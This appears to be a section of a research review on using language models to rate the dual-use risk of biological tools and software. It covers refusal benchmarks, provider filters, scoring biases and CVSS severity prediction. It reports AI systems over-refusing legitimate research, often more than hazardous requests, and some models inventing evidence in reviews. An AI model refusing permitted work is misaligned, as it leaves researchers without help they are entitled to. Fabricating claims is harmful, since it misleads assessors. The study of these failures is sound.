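A technical document can describe something dangerous in mild language or something harmless in alarming language. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can tell these cases apart. Most agents refused legitimate research more often than hazardous requests, and most refusals came from the AI companies' filters, before the model had made any judgement.

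### Two kinds of task, two ways of asking

Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks for the test. They adapted 61 from published research, and each of these cites a study in which a biologist might have needed the same analysis. One is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. Many of the 61 contain words like "pathogen" or "toxin". Wintermute and colleagues claim that a company refusing these tasks would be stricter than the journals that published the research, but not that the tasks are perfectly safe.

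The other 46 tasks are fictional. Each reads like a request for help with ordinary laboratory work, but fulfilling it would be hazardous. Only someone who analyses the attached data would see the hazard, so recognising it takes technical skill as well as caution.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI using agent software, the program that lets a model open files and use other tools. They tested six of the models with two kinds of agent software, which made 16 combinations of model and software. Each combination ran every task three times.

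In the direct framing, the researchers gave the agent the task as a normal request and recorded whether it tried to answer. In the judging framing, they told the agent that the task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern, then asked it to accept or refuse and to pick its reasons from a fixed list.

A refusal can come from the model or from a provider filter, a separate safeguard that the AI company runs. The filter can block a request before or after the model responds. If it blocks the request before then, nobody learns how the model would have responded.

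### When agents had to do the task

In the direct framing, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both. Filters accounted for most of the refusals in most combinations. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model declined only 4%.

Combinations that refused more legitimate tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues infer that surface vocabulary led to both kinds of refusal. The legitimate tasks contained many words likely to trigger a filter. The specialists had kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, but these still contained technical phrases, such as "protein expression", that a filter might associate with dual-use research.

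The correlation is weak evidence for this on its own. A company with strict safeguards will refuse more tasks of both kinds than a company with loose ones, whatever the safeguards respond to. The 16 combinations are also not independent, because they come from only four companies.

A better reason to suspect vocabulary is that nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often, and these had more alarming words but less serious hazards. The gap grew from biosafety level 1 to level 3, which requires stricter laboratory containment. That fits the vocabulary explanation if text about more dangerous organisms contains more of the words that filters react to. A direct test would vary the vocabulary while keeping the biology the same, but the researchers do not report one.

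### When agents had to judge the task

The judging framing is closer to dual-use assessment because the agent examines the material and gives a verdict without having to produce anything hazardous. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks in this framing, compared with 13% when they had to carry out the tasks. A refusal counted as correct only if the agent gave at least one reason that a human reviewer had also chosen.

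The improvement is small. Each combination had 138 runs (46 tasks, three runs each), so the percentages correspond to 20 to 27 correct refusals, compared with 18 in the direct framing. Even if all the runs were independent, a difference of nine or more refusals would arise by chance about one time in seven. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so the result is even less certain.

Provider filters add to the uncertainty. The 138 runs appear to include those that a filter blocked before the model reached a verdict. For example, if a filter blocked 48 runs and the model correctly refused 27 of the other 90, its success rate would be 30% on the tasks it judged. Without the filter, its rate across all 138 could have been anywhere from 20%, if it missed the hazard in all 48 of those runs, to 54%, if it recognised every one. Wintermute and colleagues call their estimates preliminary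 for this reason and want a larger set of unblocked runs.

With one kind of agent software, GPT-5.5 refused 20% of legitimate tasks when asked to judge them, and the filter blocked another 40%. The model had refused only 4% when asked to do them. Asking for a judgement seems to have made it more likely to refuse any task, so the few extra correct refusals may not reflect a better understanding of the hazards. Its 20% refusal rate on legitimate tasks is about the same as the best rate of correct refusals on hazardous ones. This comparison slightly disadvantages the model, because refusing a hazardous task for the wrong reason did not count as correct.

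An agent could list several reasons and needed only one to match, which made the marking lenient. Legitimate tasks were marked more strictly, because the only correct response was to accept the task and flag no concerns. An expert might sensibly accept the cobra toxin task but note that the methods have some potential for misuse, and that answer would be marked wrong. A test designed for assessors would require a score on each criterion instead of a yes or no.

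### When the wording does reveal the hazard

An earlier benchmark, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), used prompts that openly included the dangerous material. It contains 47 sets of three prompts about designing or analysing proteins, and only the target protein changes within each set. The benign target is a human protein with no biosecurity warning, the borderline target comes from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use target is a toxin or comes from an organism under especially strict controls.

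Nineteen models each received all 141 prompts five times, and their overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Youden's J measures how well a model told the targets apart. It is the share of dual-use prompts the model refused minus the share of benign prompts it refused. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means none.

| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | Youden's J |
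|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate but barely distinguished between the targets. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra strictness of Opus 4.7 only added refusals of benign prompts, which more than doubled.

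A high J does not show that a model can recognise a hidden hazard. Weidener and colleagues sorted the targets using official lists and database labels, and the prompts name the target. One dual-use prompt describes its target as a toxin and a "select agent", the US government's term for the pathogens and toxins it regulates most closely. A filter that matched names against the same lists could score 1 without analysing any biology. Refusing a dual-use prompt is also not always the right response, because a protein that binds to a toxin could lead to an antidote.

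One result suggests that safeguards respond to more than the names of pathogens. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict its structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. The researchers think the safeguards may respond to how directly someone could use the output. But they did not test different phrasings, so they cannot rule out that the usual terms for enzyme design triggered the refusals.

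This matters for a tool like SudsFold, the fictional program for improving detergent enzymes, because its paper would be about making enzymes more stable. Anthropic's models refused every request to improve the stability of a harmless human protein, though there were only three such prompts. Those prompts asked for design work, and the models might be less likely to refuse a request to rate a paper about it.

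### A blocked request is a missing rating

Saying that the purpose is assessment may not help. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of legitimate tasks both when GPT-5.5 had to do them and when it had to judge them. Weidener and colleagues also told two Anthropic models that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, but the models still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt in the sample.

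Anyone who uses a commercial model to rate many biology papers should therefore expect some requests to be blocked, especially those about pathogens, toxins and protein design. Across all the models in RefusalBench, 20.0% of benign prompts and 41.8% of dual-use prompts were refused. Ratings will be missing most often for the documents that a dual-use assessment most needs to cover.

A block is weak evidence that a tool is high-risk, because it mostly indicates that the text contains sensitive language. In BioSecBench-Refusal, blocks were more common on legitimate tasks than on hazardous ones. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 tools, a filter blocks 20 of the 50 concerning tools and 30 of the 950 harmless ones, and the model rates the rest as accurately as before. The model's results then depend on how the researchers treat the 50 blocked tools.

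| Treatment of blocked tools | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 24 of 30 (80%) | 828 of 920 (90%) |
| Count them as low risk | 24 of 50 (48%) | 858 of 950 (90%) |
| Count them as high risk | 44 of 50 (88%) | 828 of 950 (87%) |

Leaving the blocked tools out makes the results look normal, even though 20 concerning tools have no rating. Counting them as high risk gives the model credit for 20 tools that it never assessed. Counting them as low risk is the most dangerous choice, and it could happen by accident. In the preprint study by Sharma and colleagues, software entered a zero for any criterion that the model did not list. Software that handled an empty reply the same way would give a blocked paper zero on every criterion, making it look completely safe. The safest approach is to record "no rating" and send the document to an expert.

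*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) shows how a filter can distort the evaluation of whatever comes after it. Mahato added a second safeguard behind Claude Opus 4.5 and tested the combination on RefusalBench prompts. The combination stopped all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 benign ones. However, the provider refused all 47 dual-use prompts before the second safeguard could judge them, so the results can't show whether that safeguard distinguishes dual-use prompts from benign ones.

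Another safeguard in the same study, based on a Gemini model, stopped two more benign prompts than the provider had, but only because the study's rules counted replies in the wrong format as interventions. Every valid verdict it gave was "allow". An assessment that treats failed replies as high-risk ratings would likewise make a model with formatting errors look cautious.

Sometimes the rating comes from a different model than the one the assessor chose. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a filter passes certain biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities. An update in August reduced these switches by about 85%, mainly for everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Two models can apply the same rubric differently, so assessors need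 to record which model answered each request.

Filters also change without any change to the model's name. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology questions, 398 of them risky enough that a model should refuse them for general users. They retested four leading models on 2 July, a few weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12. Claude Opus 4.8's had stayed about the same. A team that rated one batch of papers in May and another in July could have had very different gaps in its data from refusals.

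There is little evidence on newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports that Beam refused 64.6% of the risky questions in BioTIER and answered 97.2% of the benign ones. BioTIER measures responses to direct questions, so these results do not show whether Beam can find a hazard in attached data. Nobody appears to have published BioSecBench-Refusal results for a model released since July 2026. Outside groups would need permission to run the full test, because Wintermute and colleagues have made only two of its 107 tasks public.

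### Getting access to a model that will answer

Some AI companies offer less restricted models to organisations they have vetted. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists biosafety, biosecurity and compliance work among the uses OpenAI may approve, so a dual-use assessment could plausibly qualify. Applicants must verify their identity and affiliation and show that the work fits their institution's mission. OpenAI can suspend access at its own discretion, which could interrupt an assessment meant to run continuously. It has also offered GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-sciences model, to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

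Anthropic has offered narrower access. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone but passes life-science research requests to Opus models. Mythos 5.1 can handle these requests, but only a set of US organisations could use it when it launched in September. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is also available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

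Vetted users may still run into filters. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers only a "less restricted version" of its services. Marshall and colleagues recommend giving verified scientists access to most dual-use biology but refusing the most dangerous material to almost everyone except people who test the safeguards. If companies follow this advice, assessors could get no rating for the few documents that matter most. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how often its filters block vetted users.

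Choosing a different commercial model can also help. Mahato found that providers refused about a third of legitimate biology questions sent to Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, but none sent to Gemini 3.5 or OpenAI's o4-mini. Filters change quickly, so these figures may already be out of date.

Running a model on the assessor's own computers removes the provider's filter and prevents the model from changing without warning. This requires an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Sharma and colleagues used one, GPT-OSS-120B, for their second set of scores. The model itself can still refuse questions, but most open-weight models do so less often than the strictest commercial ones. In BioTIER, GPT-OSS-120B refused 47.1% of the risky questions, the highest rate among open-weight models, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%.

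Published refusal rates are only a rough guide to how often a model will refuse in practice. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, refused 91.5% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench but answered at least about 98% of the benign questions in BioTIER. The two tests used different prompts and may have been run through different services. An assessor should therefore try a model on a sample of real documents before relying on it.

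A model that answers every request may still judge risk poorly. Every model in BioSecBench-Refusal ran behind a provider filter, so the study cannot show whether an unfiltered model would recognise more of the concealed hazards. Running the study's judging tasks on local models, and on commercial models through a trusted-access programme, would test this.

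## What distorts a model's scores?

A language model can describe a document accurately and still give it a misleading score, because the score also depends on the layout of the rubric, the tone of the document and the version of the model. Researchers have measured these effects mostly in essay marking, peer review and the grading of chatbot answers. Nobody appears to have measured them in dual-use ratings, where they could be larger or smaller.

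### The rubric's order, wording and scale

Choosing a score from a list resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and many models favour options in certain positions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight models rate stories, news summaries and chatbot answers. They rotated the five possible scores so that each appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased model would have picked each position 20% of the time. On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position.

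Moving a criterion to a different place in the prompt also changed its average score, by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two models that Sharma and colleagues used to score biology preprints, the largest shift was 0.54 points. A criterion such as "ease of misuse" could therefore average 2.7 in one position and 3.2 in another, crossing a cut-off of 3.

Rewording a rubric can change which model is strictest. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark student essays in Portuguese and English, then repeated part of the test with a paraphrased rubric. The ranking of the models from most lenient to most severe barely changed in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). A team that chose the strictest model for a dual-use screen might find that it is no longer the strictest after minor edits to the rubric's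 wording.

*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found that changing a scale's numerical range altered the results, even after the scores were converted to a common 0–100 scale. If a dual-use rubric switched from a five-point to a ten-point scale, doubling the old cut-off might not flag the same tools.

### Bunching on part of the scale

Models often use only a few of the available scores. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 recent models review 24 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference, and rate them from 1 to 4. All but two of the models' 475 reviews gave a 2 or a 3, compared with 60 of 72 human reviews. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a small test on Thai bar-exam essays in which all 15 of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written analyses were coherent.

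Models sometimes avoid the ends of a scale, possibly because a middling score is rarely far wrong. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when models scored clock drawings, a test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. The models tended to turn 0s into 1s and 5s into 4s. In dual-use assessment, a model with this tendency might never give the 5 that a rubric reserves for the most dangerous tools, and might give a 4 to both worrying and catastrophic ones.

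Asking a model how a document compares with others can recover some of the lost information. When two GPT models rated papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected, their ratings separated the two groups no better than guessing. Guo also asked the models to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. By these estimates, an accepted paper outranked a rejected one 66% of the time with one model and 72% with the other.

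### Length and confident tone

Early studies found that models preferred longer answers, perhaps because length looks like thoroughness. This preference seems to have faded. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models choose between pairs of chatbot answers and found almost no correlation between length and choice (below 0.011 for every model). But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some models, including Llama, still favoured padded answers, while Claude favoured the shorter versions. The two results may differ because extra length in ordinary answers, unlike padding, often adds content.

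Neither study shows whether longer technical documents get higher risk scores. A four-page paper on SudsFold, the fictional detergent-enzyme program, might score lower than the same paper with a 60-page supplement only because it contains fewer passages that match the rubric.

Tone has a clearer effect. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 conference papers in confident and cautious versions, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six other models then reviewed both versions and consistently gave the confident ones better reviews.

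Some of this effect may be a penalty for unusually heavy hedging. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. An automated check also found the cautious versions somewhat less faithful to the original claims. Still, a model might give SudsFold a higher capability score if its paper says the program "reliably stabilises proteins" than if it says the program "may help to stabilise some proteins", even if the laboratory results are identical.

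### Invented evidence, silence and authors' claims

A model generates its reasons the same way it generates its scores, so the reasons can be false. Of 284 reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, 19 included a claim to recognise the paper, yet all 19 papers first appeared online at least three months after the model's release. The model rated 15 of those papers acceptable.

Misreadings are more common. Guo used another model to check the weaknesses listed by two Claude versions against the text of 30 papers. The text contradicted 5% of the weaknesses from Opus 5.5 and 8% of those from Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 typically listed 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12, so each made roughly one false statement per paper. These rates are approximate because the checker could also be wrong. In a dual-use assessment, the rating could change if a model falsely stated that the developers had tested a design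 on a toxin.

A model scores the text it receives, and a paper that never mentions misuse contains little to justify a high score. No published study appears to have tested directly whether models treat that omission as evidence of safety. In the closest test, Guo deleted the authors' stated limitations from 21 papers. Compared with deleting background text of the same length, this lowered the average percentile by 1.1 points for two GPT models and 1.4 for Opus 5.5, and both changes could be due to chance.

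Leaving out limitations therefore did not improve the scores. But a reviewer can find many scientific weaknesses in a paper's methods and results, whereas the SudsFold paper contains no experiments on harmful proteins. Models can also make the opposite error. The models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested gave some clinical trials lower scores because they failed to retrieve protocols that existed.

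A model may accept authors' description of their own work because the abstract states the conclusion plainly, while checking that conclusion requires comparing it with the results. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model gave a paper higher scores after researchers added unsupported praise to its abstract and conclusion. Newer models do question claims, but to different degrees. In Guo's study, GPT models objected in 50% to 79% of their reviews that claims went beyond the evidence, while Gemini models did so in 17% to 33%.

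Taking a paper's claims at face value can push a tool's risk score either way. A boast about what the tool can design may raise the score, while a sentence such as "we removed toxins from the training data, so the tool cannot design them" may lower it even if nobody has tested the claim. Authors with an interest in the score may also word their papers to influence the model.

### Score changes when the model is updated

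A new version of a model can give the same documents very different scores. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% as acceptable, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated 10% as acceptable. No paper's rating went up. In a smaller test, both versions were told that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, but Opus 4.6 still accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

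Newer versions are not always stricter, though. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that an update to Qwen made it more lenient towards research proposals, and that an update to Mistral Small left it barely able to distinguish between proposals.

| Update | Documents | Change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 183 conference papers | Share rated acceptable fell from 62% to 10% | Guo |
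| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 conference papers | Share rated acceptable fell from 68% to 15% | Guo |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 977 student essays | Average fell by 133 points out of 1,000 | Sunkavalli |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 977 student essays | Average rose by 125 points out of 1,000 | Sunkavalli |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 300 research proposals | New version gave 93% of proposals the same score | Zhang and Yang |

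If a new model version moves all the scores by a similar amount, a team can adjust its cut-off. If it changes the documents' ranking, the team needs to score them again. If it gives nearly all of them the same score, the team should not use it for that task. Zhang and Yang propose telling these cases apart with about 200 test runs on documents of known quality before switching.

Without such a check, a continuously updated index of biological tools could show a sudden fall in the number of high-risk tools when only the model had changed. Sunkavalli found that a check in which the old and new versions scored the same 20 essays would usually detect four of the five version changes in the study, although the smallest change required about 100 essays.

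Staying with the old version is not always possible, because providers withdraw models. One of the 12 models in Sunkavalli's study became unavailable partway through. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) also points out that keeping the same version does not remove the variation between runs.

### Why several models can make the same mistake

A majority vote among several models works well only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

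Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to scoring documents against a rubric. For a typical pair of models from different companies, one model's differences from a human's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 with the other's. Some of that correlation may come from oddities in the human ratings, since both models were compared with the same ones.

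Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models make the same error:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 tools, a model missed 10 of the 50 concerning ones, an error rate of 20%. If a second model had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the first model's, both would miss the same two concerning tools, or 4%. If the correlation were 0.25, both would miss the same four, or 8%. Gorbett and colleagues measured that average correlation for models' written answers to true-or-false claims.

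Flagging every tool that either model flags would therefore reduce the misses from ten to four. But it would also raise the false alarms from 95 to about 159, assuming the two models' false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

Choosing models from different families does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 vs. 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% vs. 9.8%), and it was slightly higher when the researchers read the activity another way.

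Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

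At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved.

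A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a popular wrong answer. No voting rule can help when every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in one test failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems.

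The researchers could see the shared mistakes in those tests because they had answer keys, which dual-use assessments usually lack. If every model reads the same paper about detergent and overlooks that SudsFold accepts any protein sequence, their unanimous low score will look reassuring. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) recommends treating agreement between models as weak evidence and disagreement as a reason for a person to check.

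### What each remedy fixes

Requiring a quoted passage for every score makes invented evidence easy to catch, but a model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine quotation, as Huang and colleagues found with the randomisation list. A quotation also cannot show what a paper leaves out. Even when models work from the same evidence, their scores can differ. When Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of two models identical facts about each proposal, the gap between their scores hardly narrowed.

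Sharpton and colleagues recommend that models enter a set value, such as "NR" for "not reported", when information is missing. This is sensible, but they do not measure how well it works, and they warn that a model can still invent a plausible answer. As with blocked documents, the software that combines the scores must not treat missing answers as zeros. Reporting the number of unanswered criteria next to the total would keep these gaps visible.

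Better evidence supports asking narrower questions. When a model scores several criteria at once, its assessment of one can spill over into its scores for the others, so an alarming pathogen might also raise the score for production methods. Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved this spillover. Separate requests also remove any effect of the order of the criteria. Narrow questions also helped with the Mistral update that had given 93% of proposals the same score. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. But narrower questions do not supply missing facts or stop several models from sharing a misconception.

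Repeated runs reduce little besides random variation. In tests by Xu and colleagues, averaging over ten different orders of the score options brought the models' scores closer to human ratings. Three different orders gave 70% of that improvement, while ten runs in the same order gave only 8%. Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference. Averaging does not remove a bias that is the same in every run, such as excessive severity.

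Expert-rated examples can correct for severity, either in the prompt or as a basis for adjusting the scores afterwards. Xu and colleagues reduced the order effect by about a third by including examples of a high and a low score in the prompt, but Zhang and colleagues still found bunching with 30 scored clock drawings in the prompt.

Adjusting the scores afterwards worked better, but not well enough to rely on the model alone. Before adjustment, one harsh model in Sunkavalli's study wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Moving every score by the same amount, based on 100 human-marked essays, cut that share to 10%, but the model then wrongly passed another 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark, because a uniform adjustment cannot correct mistakes about particular essays.

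For dual-use tools, the calibration set would need enough dangerous examples to test the top of the scale, and the team would have to recalculate the adjustment after every update.

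## Can language models rate the risk of software?

Rating the risk of software can mean scoring how severe a flaw in a program is, deciding whether the program is malicious, or judging how easily someone could misuse a legitimate program. Only the third is dual-use assessment in the full sense. The same program, such as a fuzzer that searches other software for flaws, can get very different ratings on these three measures.

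| Question | Worrying answer for a fuzzer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is a flaw in it? | A crafted file lets an attacker take over the computer that runs it | The flaw report and the code |
| Is it malicious? | It secretly sends the flaws it finds to a stranger | The code, and what the program does when it runs |
| How readily could someone misuse it? | A beginner can use it to find exploitable flaws in popular programs | Tests of the tool, and a judgement about its likely users and victims |

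Measurements of how well language models judge the misuse potential of software are hard to find. Human ratings are also an unreliable standard for judging the models, since pairs of raters in CyberDualEval gave the same dual-use score only about half the time. Researchers have tested models much more thoroughly on severity scoring, which is the nearest substitute because it also requires the model to read a technical description and answer fixed questions about what an attacker could do.

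### How a flaw gets its score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. An assessor answers eight questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Security teams use the scores to help decide which flaws to fix first.

Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet take over a server by sending it a single message. Under version 3.1, the answers and their weights are as follows.

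| Criterion | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity: does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low (no) | 0.77 |
| Privileges required: what access must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction: must someone else do something, such as open a file? | None | 0.85 |
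| Scope: does the attack affect anything beyond the flawed component's security boundary? | Unchanged (no) | Decides which formula applies |
| Confidentiality: how much can the attacker read? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity: how much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability: how far can the attacker disrupt the service? | High | 0.56 |

The formula has two parts:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

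impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

They add up to 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or more are critical.

If the attacker first needed an ordinary user account, the answer for privileges required would change from none to low, and its weight from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability would fall to about 2.84 and the total to 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. This one-step change on a single criterion would lower the flaw's rating from critical to high.

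The current version of CVSS is 4.0, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System SIG*, the web page of the group that maintains it. Version 4.0 came out in November 2023 with finer criteria and a different way of determining severity, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The studies below all use version 3.1, so their results may not apply exactly to 4.0. FIRST also warns that CVSS measures severity, not risk, since attackers may never exploit a severe flaw.

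### How accurately models score flaws

Experts at the NVD used to score almost every publicly reported flaw. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the database, and since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to the flaws that matter most and left the rest unscored unless someone asks. By November, the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000, as Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported. (CVE, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public catalogue of known flaws.)

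*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could take over some of this work. It gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws and asked for the eight answers. GPT-5 did best, matching 79% of the published answers. The table compares GPT-5 with a program that always gives the most common answer.

| Criterion | Always the commonest answer | GPT-5 | Gain in points |
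|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 26 |
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 15 |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 1 |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 41 |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 9 |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 31 |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 22 |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 28 |

GPT-5's accuracy on attack complexity was among its highest, but a program that always answered "low" would do nearly as well, because about 84% of the flaws have low complexity. The other five models did worse than that program would. GPT-5's accuracy on availability was the lowest in the table, but the descriptions clearly helped it there. Tests of dual-use criteria that few tools meet also need to compare models with a program that always gives the most common answer.

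The models often confused "none" and "low" for privileges required, which is the difference between a score of 9.8 and 8.8 in the worked example. Small errors also add up across the eight criteria. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would get all eight answers right for only about 15% of flaws. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster on the same flaws.

The models also tend to make errors on the same flaws. All six gave the wrong answer on availability for 28.7% of the flaws, and a classifier that combined their answers was only one percentage point more accurate than GPT-5 alone. Jafarikhah and colleagues think the descriptions often leave out information needed for scoring. Longer descriptions did not lead to more accurate scores, so the missing details probably matter more than length.

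As a check, the researchers added each flaw's catalogue number to the prompt. Accuracy rose sharply because the models could recall the published scores, so the researchers left the numbers out of the main test. A test of a dual-use assessor could have the same problem if the prompt names a famous hacking tool, since the model may have read other people's opinions of it.

A small model can learn to imitate official scores quite well. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) trained Phi-3.5-mini on software flaws from 2022 and 2023, then tested it on 36,325 from 2024. The model matched all eight official answers for 48.8% of the 2024 flaws and the severity level for 69.9%. But a much simpler method, which only weighs the words in a description, reached 44.1% and 67.1%. Much of an official score can therefore be predicted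 from the description's vocabulary, so matching it does not show that a model understands the flaw.

The trained model also tended to score flaws too high. It gave a score of 9.8 to 20.0% of the flaws, while the NVD gave that score to 10.5%. It found 77% of the critical flaws, but more than half of the flaws it rated critical were not. It recognised only 11.4% of the low-severity flaws, which made up less than 2% of its training data. In two of the errors that Dixit and colleagues examined, the flaw's description did not clearly explain the conditions that had lowered the official score.

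Their results also show the limits of having a model answer narrow questions and software calculate the overall score. The calculation makes the score consistent with the answers but cannot correct wrong answers. Before training, Phi-3.5-mini gave overall scores that matched its own eight answers only 3.4% of the time. Calculating the scores from those answers raised the share of correct severity levels from 20.8% to 43.5%, but the average error grew from 1.58 points to 2.08.

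All these descriptions were short texts written to explain a flaw, unlike the documents that dual-use assessors usually have. In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of using rougher material, such as early bug reports and mailing-list posts. A small language model trained on NVD descriptions had an average error of 0.89 points on such descriptions and 1.31 points on the early reports.

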